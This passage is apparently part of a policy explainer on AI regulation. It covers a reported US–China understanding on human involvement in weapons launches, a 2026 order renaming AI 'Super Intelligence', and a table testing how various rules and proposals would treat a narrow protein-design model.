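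If both countries kept to it, neither could let a missile alarm launch weapons by itself, the kind of danger Alan Bundy and others had feared since the 1980s. But "involved" is a weak word and might cover an officer who only switched on the machine that morning. Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not its operator has time to refuse.

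### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

The "SI" in that headline stands for "Super Intelligence", a new official American term for AI. In September 2026 Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported. On 29 September he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

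Under the order, a spam filter in a federal office is called "Super Intelligence", though its abilities and legal status are unchanged. The order would not change what the Sanders–Casar bill bans, because the bill has its own definition of superintelligence. But the order makes official documents harder to interpret. A promise to keep Super Intelligence under control could refer to a machine that outthinks everyone or to the software that sorts a department's mail, and readers have to find the definition to know which.

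### One protein-design model under all the rules

Suppose a company trains a model that only designs proteins. A biologist specifies a molecule for the protein to attach to, and the model proposes amino acid sequences. The biologist chooses some, orders the DNA and tests the results. The model may design proteins better than any person can, but it cannot hold a conversation or order the DNA itself.

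AI tools that design proteins could help create medicines, but they could also help someone disguise a toxin. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that they often got past the software that DNA suppliers use to spot suspicious orders. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the study does not show that every design would have been toxic.

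| Proposal or rule | What happens to the protein model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Allowed | A person reads its proposals and decides what to do |
| Scientist AI | No objection on grounds of agency | It has no way to act and no evident goals of its own |
| Aguirre's proposal | Ordinary liability, but perhaps a stricter licence | It is narrow and passive, though it may have dangerous expertise |
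| EU duties for high-risk uses | Probably do not apply | Protein design is not a listed use |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Probably do not apply | It is too narrow and probably below the computing threshold |
| Sanders–Casar definitions of superintelligence | Do not apply | It can do only one kind of task and cannot disempower anyone by itself |
| Sanders–Casar precursor traits | Possibly banned | It might help someone to design a biological weapon |
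| US directive on autonomous weapons | Does not apply | It does not select or attack targets |
| Reported US–China understanding | Does not apply | It makes no military decisions |
| "Super Intelligence" order | Federal agencies use a new name for it | The order changes the term and not the legal definition |

Most of the rules do not restrict AlphaFold because it is narrow, cannot act, or needed little computing power. By Aguirre's figures, training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. ESM3, a much larger protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 operations, still only a tenth of the threshold in the EU Act and the Sanders–Casar bill.

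A regulator could set a lower computing threshold for biology models. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 would have exceeded the lower threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even a lower threshold would be a crude test of danger, since a model that designs vaccines may need as much computing power as one that designs toxins.

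The precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill are the only item in the table that could lead to an outright ban on the model. Yet the model might also produce the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar told reporters he was excited about. Whether the bill banned it would depend on the meaning of "uplift", in particular on whether the model has to help an attacker more than the tools biologists already have. Regulators could test this the way Hong and colleagues tested chatbots, by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. If they found little difference, a ban would hinder medical progress considerably and make few people safer.

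The company might later connect its model to a general-purpose agent that chooses which proteins to make, orders the DNA and runs a robotic laboratory. The protein model would be the same, but a person would no longer read its proposals, so it would not be part of a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Under Aguirre's proposal, the combined system might have all three properties and face strict liability. In Europe, the company that trained the agent's underlying model could already have duties for systemic risk. Neither set of rules would cover the protein model if someone assessed it separately, so a regulator would have to inspect the whole laboratory to find that nobody was checking the designs.
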